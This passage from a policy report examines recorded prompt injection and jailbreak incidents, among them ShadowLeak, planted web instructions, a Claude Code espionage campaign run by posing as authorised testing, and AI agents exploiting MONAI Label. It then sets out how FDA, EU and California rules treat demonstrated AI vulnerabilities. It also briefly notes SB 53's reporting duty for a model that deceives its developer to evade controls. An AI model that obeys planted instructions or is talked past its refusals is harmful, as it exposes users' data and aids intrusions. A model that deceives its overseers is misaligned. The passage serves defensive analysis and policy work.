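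A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent collect private information from the inbox and send it out. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the leak might not have appeared in the security logs of the user's company. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

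### Planted instructions on the web

Attackers, pranksters and website owners plant instructions for AI systems on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. The researchers checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387.

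Many of these injections are hard to call attacks. Site operators had placed about 80% of those in the main sample on their own sites. Across all sources, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect content from AI systems and 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations, for example with instructions to treat one page as the only trustworthy source on its subject.

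The researchers then gave such pages to 13 models in 5,200 trials. Some smaller models followed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are far below the 94% that Lee and colleagues recorded in simulated medical conversations, probably because most of the planted text was crude and written for no particular system.

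The study may also have missed the most dangerous attacks. A search for familiar phrases cannot find an attack that avoids them, as the EchoLeak email did, and a crawl of public pages includes no private email or medical records. Khodayari and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that attempts are common, but little evidence of how often a skilled attacker succeeds against a chosen target.

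Google carried out a similar search. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes passages in which Google describes sites that tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete every file on the computer. Google considers that simple attack unlikely to work. Most cases looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, who had not adopted the more advanced methods in published research. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

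Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation in the wild. By that standard, prompt injection against general AI agents already has a record of abuse, though little harm has been documented.

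### Jailbreaks in espionage and crime

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which its model carried out most of the tasks. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

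The attackers told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions. Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

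Most of what is publicly known about this campaign comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing vigilant but little reason to invent a successful misuse of its own product. Its disclosure shows that a jailbreak contributed to real intrusions, but not how much worse the attackers would have done without one, since they could have used another model or more people.

Later reports describe similar deceptions. Knowledge Hub Media's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find a Zero-Day Exploit* relays an account that a group allegedly linked to China got Google's Gemini to research flaws in router software by having it play an expert. In July 2026, the security company Deepwatch reported that intruders had used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to plan attacks and get around security measures, and had then got Claude Code to run the commands by persuading it that it was an authorised tester.

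Other cases involve AI without a confirmed jailbreak. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to build an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They planned to use it on many targets at once. Google did not believe they had used Gemini, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). The same Google report describes Android malware that uses Gemini to navigate a victim's phone, according to The Next Web.

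Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker was apparently unsophisticated, so AI may have helped them more than it would help a state's spies. Counting only jailbreaks would miss much of this activity, because a model may help with a harmless-looking request without being jailbroken.

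Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* covers a campaign in which DeepSeek selected targets and tried to exploit them automatically. Unit 42, which investigated the campaign, confirmed that the attackers stole data from three systems and ran commands on 11 others. Those totals combine automated and manual attempts, so they do not measure what the model achieved alone.

### The MONAI Label intrusion

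In the recorded case closest to medicine, AI agents attacked ordinary software. MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. In September 2026, a hacker's AI agents found a zero-day flaw in MONAI Label and used it to take over a university's server.

This was a conventional software flaw. The server did not check where it was saving uploaded files and, by default, did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could write files outside the intended folder. Exploiting the flaw did not require jailbreaking or misleading a medical AI model, and a non-medical server could have had the same flaw.

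The hacker used Cairn, an open-source framework that directs AI agents in penetration tests. In its summary of the investigation, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes "minimal human involvement". The hacker supplied a list of university servers in East Asia and the goal "obtain shell access", which means gaining the ability to run commands on a machine.

*Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without getting in. They also tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server without success. On the third target, they went from mapping MONAI Label to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

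The hacker gained full control of the medical-imaging server only in a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Amazon believes the hacker broke into a second university the same way but has not confirmed it. It links the hacker to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets. An intruder with full control of such a server could change the labels on scans and so corrupt any model trained on them, but nothing published suggests that this happened.

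The dates show how long an attack can stay out of the public record:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The campaign begins |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the hacker's server |
| 19 October | MONAI Label's developers add a fix to the source code |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report |
| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue and gives federal agencies three days to act |

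CISA's catalogue showed no sign of exploitation for about eleven weeks after the campaign began. On 21 November there was still no fixed version to install, so users had to turn on the login feature or block outside access. Amazon learned of the attack only because the hacker had left Cairn's control panel on the internet without a password, so anyone could read the prompts and the agents' output.

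### The increase in autumn 2026

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual report on 3 November 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was uncovering vulnerabilities at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents.

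The two statements describe slightly different things, so they do not contradict each other. But they suggest that official assessments can lag weeks behind attackers' activity, which matters if a manufacturer or AI developer plans to wait for an official warning before acting.

Attackers used frameworks like Cairn, which developers had built for authorised testing. The most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, lists other attacks involving Artex on financial institutions in South Korea and Japan. Cairn was also used in intrusions at US aerospace companies and in a criminal group's attacks on online retailers.

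According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses in the attacks it described were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. MONAI Label is an exception because its flaw was previously unknown, but requiring a login or keeping the server off the open internet would probably have stopped that attack too.

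Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributes the lower costs largely to the frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission. A criminal with an open model may not need a jailbreak.

### Biological and other mass harm

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone using a jailbreak to prepare a biological attack or cause harm on a similar scale. The evidence of risk comes from tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's. The absence of recorded cases is weaker evidence of low risk here than it would be for website flaws, because attacks on this scale were very rare before AI models existed.

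Suppose that serious attempts at a biological attack happened once every 20 years on average before chatbots, and that help from AI has doubled the rate to once every 10 years. If attempts are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release is 82% at the old rate and 67% at the new one. Seeing no attempts in four years is therefore only slightly more likely if AI has made no difference, even if every attempt becomes known.

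A person who asks a model for help with a pathogen may give up, fail in the laboratory or get a refusal, and none of these would show up as an attack. If the model is hosted, the developer may have a record of the request. Counts of such requests, and of how many got past the safeguards, would be better evidence about the risk than the absence of a catastrophe. Developers would have to publish the counts in a form that would not help anyone make another attempt.

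### Who could notice an attack

The developer of a hosted model can inspect requests and answers, which is how Anthropic could describe the spying campaign in such detail. But attackers can make this inspection much less useful. In the case that Deepwatch describes, Anthropic could have seen the commands that Claude Code ran but not the planning done in DeepSeek. An illegal reseller may also mix many customers' requests in one account, so banning the account does not identify the attacker.

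Only the user sees what happens in a model that runs on their own computer, so investigators have to look for its effects elsewhere. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy systems received requests from Artex agents that included the agents' own notes on earlier attacks. That discovery was lucky, as was that of Cairn's open control panel. The NCSC notes that today's frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Asking a downloaded model for written instructions creates no activity on anyone else's network to detect.

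In a clinic, an attack is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. Suppose a hospital's AI model normally misses 20 of every 100 cancers, which is within the range Clusmann and colleagues found without any attack. If planted text makes it miss one more, no audit would pick out the extra case. A doctor who catches the error will probably correct it and move on, since the model makes such errors anyway.

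Clinics do have one advantage, which is that the planted text may still be in the scan or letter. A hospital can search for it later if it keeps the exact file the model received, not just the model's answer. Somebody must still think to look, and finding text too faint for a person to read requires software.

### What reports and databases would capture

Adverse event reports for medical devices would capture few of these attacks. If the assistant that reads the poisoned referral letter is not a device, a patient's injury may never enter the device reporting system. If it is a device, someone still has to connect the injury to its advice. The report would then probably describe a wrong recommendation, and unless an investigator found the hidden text, the cause would look like a model error. A wrong answer that a pharmacist caught in time might not be reported.

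AI incident databases have a wider scope but depend heavily on what is already public. For example, Bureau of AI's entry on MONAI Label, *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026), draws on Amazon's account. Someone counting entries about medicine and AI might include it as an attack on medical AI, although the attacker was the one using AI. Conversely, a database that requires actual harm would leave out EchoLeak.

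Developers' threat reports are the best source on misuse of hosted models, but the developers choose which cases to publish. A company may not report an embarrassing failure or an ongoing investigation. Independent measurements like Khodayari and colleagues' avoid this problem, but they are possible only where the attack leaves publicly visible evidence.

In the table, "routine" means that investigators keep finding new cases, not that most attempts succeed. The label is partly a judgement for jailbreaks in cybercrime, because many reports of AI-assisted attacks do not record whether the attacker had to get past a refusal.

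| Kind of attack | Status in December 2026 | Best source | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial medical images | None recorded | FDA's cybersecurity page, on devices in general | Latest alert January 2025 |
| Prompt injection in clinical tools | None recorded | Zhang and colleagues, on the lack of evidence | 2026 |
| Prompt injection in general AI agents | Routine, mostly crude | Khodayari and colleagues | April 2026 |
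| Jailbreaks used for cybercrime | Routine, with a jailbreak confirmed in some cases | Anthropic on the spying campaign; NCSC on AI-assisted attacks in general | November 2025; November 2026 |
| Jailbreaks used toward biological or other mass harm | None publicly confirmed | UK AI Security Institute, on tests only | December 2025 |

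## How current rules treat a proof-of-concept attack on AI

If an AI model is part of a medical device, the FDA's cybersecurity rules apply, and the manufacturer has to assess a demonstrated attack even if it has harmed no one. The laws on general-purpose models mostly require urgent reporting only after actual harm. A jailbreak shown only in a test may still oblige the developer to reassess its safeguards, but the developer usually decides what to do next.

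### AI inside a medical device

FDA's premarket guidance of February 2026 sets out five security objectives that may apply to devices containing AI: authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. Hidden text that changes a model's reading of a scan would compromise integrity.

FDA also wants manufacturers to treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities or weak security controls as a reasonably foreseeable failure and to address it in the design. Prompt injection is so widely documented that a manufacturer could hardly call it unforeseeable. The documentation FDA expects depends on the device's cybersecurity risk, which may differ from its general software risk. A model that summarises letters could pose little risk from ordinary errors but need extensive security work because the letters come from outside the hospital.

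FDA gives more detail in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). FDA lists seven examples of AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen:

- data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from
- model inversion or theft
- model evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to get a wrong classification
- data leakage
- overfitting
- bias
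- performance drift

FDA's list does not name prompt injection or jailbreaks, though FDA says the list is incomplete. Evasion covers the altered images that Finlayson and colleagues described, and arguably text planted in a scan. The term fits a jailbroken chatbot less well, because the chatbot has not misclassified anything.

The document was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor reported that FDA aimed to finalise it within 12 months. It already seems to influence reviews. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that FDA's security questions about AI devices have increased dramatically, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm sees only its own clients' applications, but a manufacturer would still be unwise to wait for the final text. FDA has also recognised an AAMI report, CR515, which expands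 the security process in SW96 to cover 15 types of threat to machine learning devices.

### Guardrails that cannot guarantee behaviour

Developers often put guardrails around a model, such as filters that block suspicious requests or answers. In an April 2026 MITRE paper, Chase and colleagues warn that guardrails "cannot necessarily guarantee full control over behavior". Many jailbreaks are designed for systems that already have such restrictions. MITRE produced the paper under a government contract, but it is not official policy.

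FDA classifies the risk that remains after safeguards, so a guardrail that stops most attacks in a test may justify a lower exploitability rating, but only if the testers adapted their attacks to it. Chase and colleagues recommend adding manual red teaming, in which experts attack the system, because people can find odd behaviour that automated tests miss.

They also recommend giving AI components no more access than they need, which limits the damage when a guardrail fails. An assistant with read-only access to a patient's drug chart might still mislead a doctor, but it could not change the prescription.

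Retesting is easier if the model is "locked", meaning that it stops learning before deployment. The manufacturer can then compare numbered versions on the same test data. A model that keeps learning in use may improve faster, but some of its changes can take effect without these checks, and attackers have more chances to feed it poisoned data.

### FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to seek views on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper is neither guidance nor a statement of policy. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice.

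There may be few generative AI devices to regulate so far. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but the consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), points to a narrow language model function that FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may disagree because a clinician supervises this function and a fixed protocol operates behind the conversation.

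#### Two axes of risk

FDA proposes to rate each function both on how independently it acts and on how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports FDA's examples. A score for future heart risk doesn't direct anyone to act, but strongly worded advice to seek emergency care does. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the AI acts equally independently in both cases.

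*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. The comparison works for severity but only partly for probability. Independence affects the chance that a wrong output leads to harm, which is close to P2, because a doctor who must approve each action may catch the mistake. It does not affect how often attackers try to produce a wrong output, which is part of P1. A manufacturer would therefore still need a separate security assessment. An absence of attacks would not lower a system's rating on either axis.

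FDA is also considering a set of benchmark tests. One of them, according to Innolitics, would check whether a device keeps to its permitted task under adversarial prompting, prompt injection and long conversations that drift off topic. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests. If FDA adopted this test, a successful laboratory attack could count against a device before it had been used on any patients.

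#### Monitoring after sale

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Wilson Sonsini describes three possible ways to do this monitoring: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model change, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for a gradual decline in performance.

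These methods suit ordinary errors better than rare attacks. Suppose planted text corrupts 1 in 10,000 of a device's answers, and clinicians review a random sample of 500. The sample has about a 5% chance of including a corrupted answer. By the rule of three, the clinicians would have to review about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of including one, and they would then have to recognise it. Repeating the benchmarks with new attacks would be more useful, because testers would not have to wait for a real attacker.

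Innolitics strongly favours the trade because it would cut the cost of getting to market, but the firm sells help with FDA applications. Lenz notes that FDA's device centre has offered similar flexibility before but been reluctant to use it, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. For security, the trade makes sense only if the manufacturer can detect attacks and update the device quickly. If it can do neither, weaker testing before sale would leave patients with more risk.

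#### Models supplied by another company

A manufacturer may build its device on a model from a company that FDA does not regulate. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA says the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the model alone. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for a jailbreak of the underlying model if the jailbreak works on the device, even if only the model's developer can retrain the model.

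FDA suggests that AI developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device manufacturers could refer to in their applications to the agency. Innolitics says these files could include guardrails, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. A commitment to tell manufacturers about newly reported jailbreaks would also be useful, since a jailbreak can change a device's risk even when the model hasn't changed.

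### When a hospital chatbot is not a device

FDA regulates an AI model only if it counts as a device, and Congress has excluded some clinical software from that definition. The exclusion most relevant to chatbots covers certain software that supports a health care professional's decisions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA considers, among other things, whether the software supports the professional's judgement instead of replacing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exclusion.

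The hospital assistant that reads referral letters might meet these criteria if it summarises the letter, suggests a drug and gives its reasons. Software that only writes up visits or does administrative work may fall outside device law for other reasons. The discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, and Covington considers this a critical gap for developers.

Software can qualify for the exclusion because a doctor can independently review its reasoning, but prompt injection can make that review much less useful. The doctor may see a plausible explanation and a list of sources but not the hidden instruction that produced the recommendation. Checking the explanation against the patient's record might reveal the mistake, but a busy doctor may check only whether the explanation makes sense.

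A chatbot's function can also change during a conversation, from giving general information to telling someone to change their medication. FDA is considering whether to judge such products over a realistic conversation, and whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes the advice any less directive. The exclusion for decision support does not cover software that advises patients, so a chatbot for patients with a medical purpose is more likely to count as a device.

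If the assistant is not a device, neither FDA's classes of controlled and uncontrolled risk nor its deadlines apply. US health privacy law still requires hospitals to assess risks to electronic patient records. This requirement would much more clearly cover an attack that exposes records than one that produces bad advice. Otherwise, much depends on the hospital's contract with the supplier. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, has proposed a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants these systems neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

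### General-purpose models under EU and California law

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers, whether or not an incident has occurred, to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model from cyberattack.

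The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A researcher's jailbreak that led to none of these would not qualify.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. Signatories must also report to the AI Office why they consider the model's risks acceptable, and update the report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

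A universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions could have that effect, especially if the explanation relied on the model refusing such questions. The company would then have to reassess the risk and, if it was no longer acceptable, reduce the risk or restrict or withdraw the model. A jailbreak that produced only rude jokes would not require this. In cases between those extremes, the company makes the first judgement, much as a device manufacturer decides whether a risk is controlled.

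#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents that qualify involve actual harm. For example, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer might therefore not have to report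 a jailbreak that contributed to one person's death under California's rules, though it probably would under the EU's.

California requires developers to report one kind of incident even if no one is injured: a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers need not report the same behaviour if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

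The duty to follow a published framework may matter more for jailbreaks. If a company promises in its framework to reassess its safeguards after a serious jailbreak and does not, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company can change that promise, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

#### Developers' own frameworks

Developers generally base their frameworks on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, required stronger protection against misuse once a model passed certain capability thresholds.

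Under this approach, a jailbreak is evidence about whether the safeguards are sufficient, even if no one has used it in an attack. It matters most when it gives access to a dangerous ability, and Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks works in much the same way. However, the company writes the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides whether its own product passes.

The table shows what each set of rules requires after a demonstrated jailbreak or prompt injection that has harmed nobody:

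| Rules | Assess | Fix | Report to an authority | Withhold or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for an AI-enabled device | Yes | Yes, if the risk is uncontrolled | Normally, if the risk is uncontrolled, with an exception for quick fixes | FDA can refuse a new device |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, if it affects systemic risk | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Not as an incident, but possibly in an updated model report | Under the Code, if the risk is unacceptable |
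| SB 53 | As the company's framework provides | As the framework provides | Generally no | As the framework provides |
| Developers' frameworks | Usually, if the capability is dangerous | If safeguards are insufficient | Varies | Possible, at the company's decision |

The FDA row combines binding law with non-binding guidance. It is still the most demanding because FDA's method covers harm to a single patient, while the EU's systemic risk rules and SB 53 focus on much larger harms.

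### Releases restricted on test evidence

Developers have restricted models before anyone used them to cause the harm in question. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because its tests could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason for more protection, as FDA does when it lets manufacturers assume worst-case exploitability.

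In April 2026, Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction resembled a compensating control because it limited access while Anthropic worked on safeguards. Claude Fable 5, the public model that followed in June, sent some requests to a weaker model as a safeguard.

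A demonstrated jailbreak does not always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke it, even though the institute could not verify the updated safeguards. A medical device manufacturer that changed a safeguard after a failed security test would normally have to show that the change worked.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause was a response to the quality of the safeguards as well as the power of the next model. The decision may not have rested on test evidence alone, because the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks six days earlier, but Anthropic did not wait for someone to misuse the models it was holding back.

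Such decisions can be quicker than regulation, but they are easier to reverse. Anthropic sets the condition for ending its pause and judges when it has met that condition. Competitors do not have to pause, so the effect on overall risk depends partly on how capable and well protected their models are.

### Disclosure without a CVE number

Some attacks on AI products get CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities. EchoLeak got one because Microsoft could identify the affected product, describe how data escaped and fix the flaw. A jailbreak of a model rarely gets one. The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a forbidden answer does not obviously harm any of these. It is also hard to tell one jailbreak from another if small changes in wording produce the same result.

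Without a CVE number, a jailbreak cannot enter CISA's catalogue or get an EPSS score, even if criminals use it every day. A medical device manufacturer that checks its software components against these databases could therefore find nothing wrong with a language model that anyone can jailbreak in minutes.

Reward programmes for researchers make a similar distinction. Google's programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product act against its user but excludes ordinary jailbreaks. Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks through a separate programme. A researcher may therefore need to work out whether a finding is a security flaw or a safety problem to know where to send it. The same prompt could be either, depending on what the model is connected to.

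*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a centre that passes reports to every developer affected. The centre addresses a difference between AI and device flaws, since a jailbreak found on one company's model may work on several others. The CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled software vulnerabilities, did something similar in April 2025 when it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies.

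Wider sharing is risky because a jailbreak is often just text that anyone can copy, and developers cannot recall models that people have downloaded. A coordination centre could publicly name the affected models and the type of harm, but give the working prompt only to those who can fix it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. A hospital or device manufacturer that uses a member's model is not part of that agreement, so it may have to rely on its contract to learn that someone has broken the model's safeguards.

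## The device rules applied to three AI vulnerabilities

FDA wrote its procedure for equipment such as pumps and pacemakers, and the procedure does not cover most general-purpose AI models. A developer could follow the same steps voluntarily, and three hypothetical cases help test whether doing so would lead to sensible decisions. In each case, a researcher reports a vulnerability on 1 September and there is no known attack on a real target. If the developer classes the risk as uncontrolled, it has until 1 October for interim measures and until 31 October for a fix, under FDA's limits of 30 and 60 days.

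### A clinical assistant that recommends the wrong drug

In a hypothetical case, a company sells hospitals an assistant that reads referral letters and suggests treatments, and the assistant counts as a medical device. A researcher hides an instruction in a test letter about a patient with a severe penicillin allergy, and the assistant recommends penicillin in 70 of 100 trials.

The assistant's essential performance is easy to define, since its suggestions must be safe for the patient in the letter. Exploitability is high because an attacker only has to get a letter to the hospital. This takes no account or password, and the staff do not have to do anything unusual. Severity is catastrophic, the top level of the FDA's scale, because a severe allergic reaction can kill.

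The hospital already has two safeguards. Its prescribing software warns about recorded allergies, but not about those that appear only in the letter, and a doctor reviews each suggestion. If the doctor overlooks 1 dangerous suggestion in 20, then 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%, of poisoned letters lead to a dangerous prescription. That is far too many when the result may be fatal, so the risk is uncontrolled.

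By 1 October, as a compensating control, the company tells hospitals to stop giving the assistant letters from outside and to have staff read them instead. FDA asks manufacturers to consider how much expertise people need to apply a control, and this one requires very little. But it takes up staff time, and a tired doctor may miss an allergy that the assistant would have noticed.

The company cannot train the model to ignore every possible planted instruction by 31 October, but it can limit what the model can do when one works. In the new version, a nurse confirms the patient's allergies against the original letter, and an ordinary program blocks any suggestion that conflicts with them. Testers then attack the new design for the company. If they can no longer get a dangerous suggestion to the doctor, the company can reasonably class the remaining risk as controlled, even though the model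 is still open to prompt injection.

### A jailbreak that could help with mass harm

In the next case, an expert spends 12 hours developing a universal jailbreak for a general-purpose model that people use over the internet. The jailbreak gets detailed answers to questions about biological weapons that the model normally refuses.

A general-purpose model has no clinical function to protect, so the developer has to choose a substitute for essential performance, such as refusing a defined set of dangerous requests. Exploitability depends on whether the attacker already has the jailbreak. Developing it from scratch might take 12 hours and considerable skill, but anyone with an account could use a published copy in minutes. A cautious developer would assume that the jailbreak will be published and rate exploitability as high.

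Real jailbreaks can also be partly universal. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Davies of the UK AI Security Institute as saying that the institute's testers needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions from Claude Fable 5. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked on multi-step tasks. A developer has to decide at what point such a finding becomes urgent.

Severity is the hardest part to judge. FDA's scale stops at the death of a patient, while the worst outcome here is the death of many people who have never used the model. How much the answers would help an attacker is also unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers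 still hold back people who want such weapons. The risk is uncontrolled on worst-case assumptions, but it may be controlled if the answers add nothing to what a library offers.

The developer can restrict biology questions to verified researchers on the day it receives the report, so waiting the 30 days FDA allows would be hard to defend. FDA's 60-day deadline is too short for a full fix, because by then the developer can block the reported technique but cannot show that there are no similar ones. FDA also wants manufacturers to describe the vulnerability to their customers, who may include the attacker. The developer would do better to give the details in confidence to regulators and to businesses that build on the model, and to tell the public only what kind of problem it has found.

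### A jailbreak that produces offensive text

In the last case, a simple role-playing request gets the same model to write crude insults. Anyone can do this, so exploitability is at its maximum. Whoever reads the insults normally asked for them, and the likely harm is temporary discomfort, which FDA's scale calls negligible. The risk is therefore controlled, and the developer can deal with it in a routine update and need not report it.

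Before closing the case, the developer should check whether the same technique works on dangerous requests and consider where customers use the model. FDA explains that a simple, unconnected thermometer may need few security controls, but that the risk is greater if it is part of a safety-critical control loop. Similarly, insults that are trivial in a general chatbot could contribute to self-harm in an app for people in a mental health crisis.

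| | Wrong drug | Help with mass harm | Offensive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | High | High once someone publishes the jailbreak | Very high |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Possibly beyond the top of the scale, but uncertain | Negligible |
| Existing controls | Doctor's review and allergy warnings, which are insufficient | Refusals and filters, which the jailbreak defeats | Little needed |
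| Verdict | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled on worst-case assumptions | Controlled |
| Interim measures | Keep outside letters away from the assistant by 1 October | Restrict access at once | None |
| Fix | Separate allergy check by 31 October | Block the reported technique and keep testing | Routine update |

A developer that ranked these vulnerabilities by ease of attack would start with the insults, while ranking them by known abuse would leave all three tied. FDA's method puts them in a more sensible order, although one of its results depends on a guess about severity.

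### What carries over from devices

#### Attackers have no failure rate

Testing a model, like testing a pump, does not measure how many people want to misuse it. But the developer of a hosted model can also search its logs. Suppose it searches 200 million past conversations for the reported jailbreak, using a method that recognises 90% of uses, and finds none. By the rule of three, the jailbreak was probably used in fewer than 3 in 180 million conversations (200 million × 0.9), or 1 in 60 million.

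If the developer followed FDA in refusing to quantify likelihood from historical data, it would waste the information in these logs. The developer can use the logs to decide whether it needs to look for victims or alert the authorities, but it should not lower the exploitability rating because of them, since they date from a time when hardly anyone knew about the jailbreak.

#### Severity sets urgency

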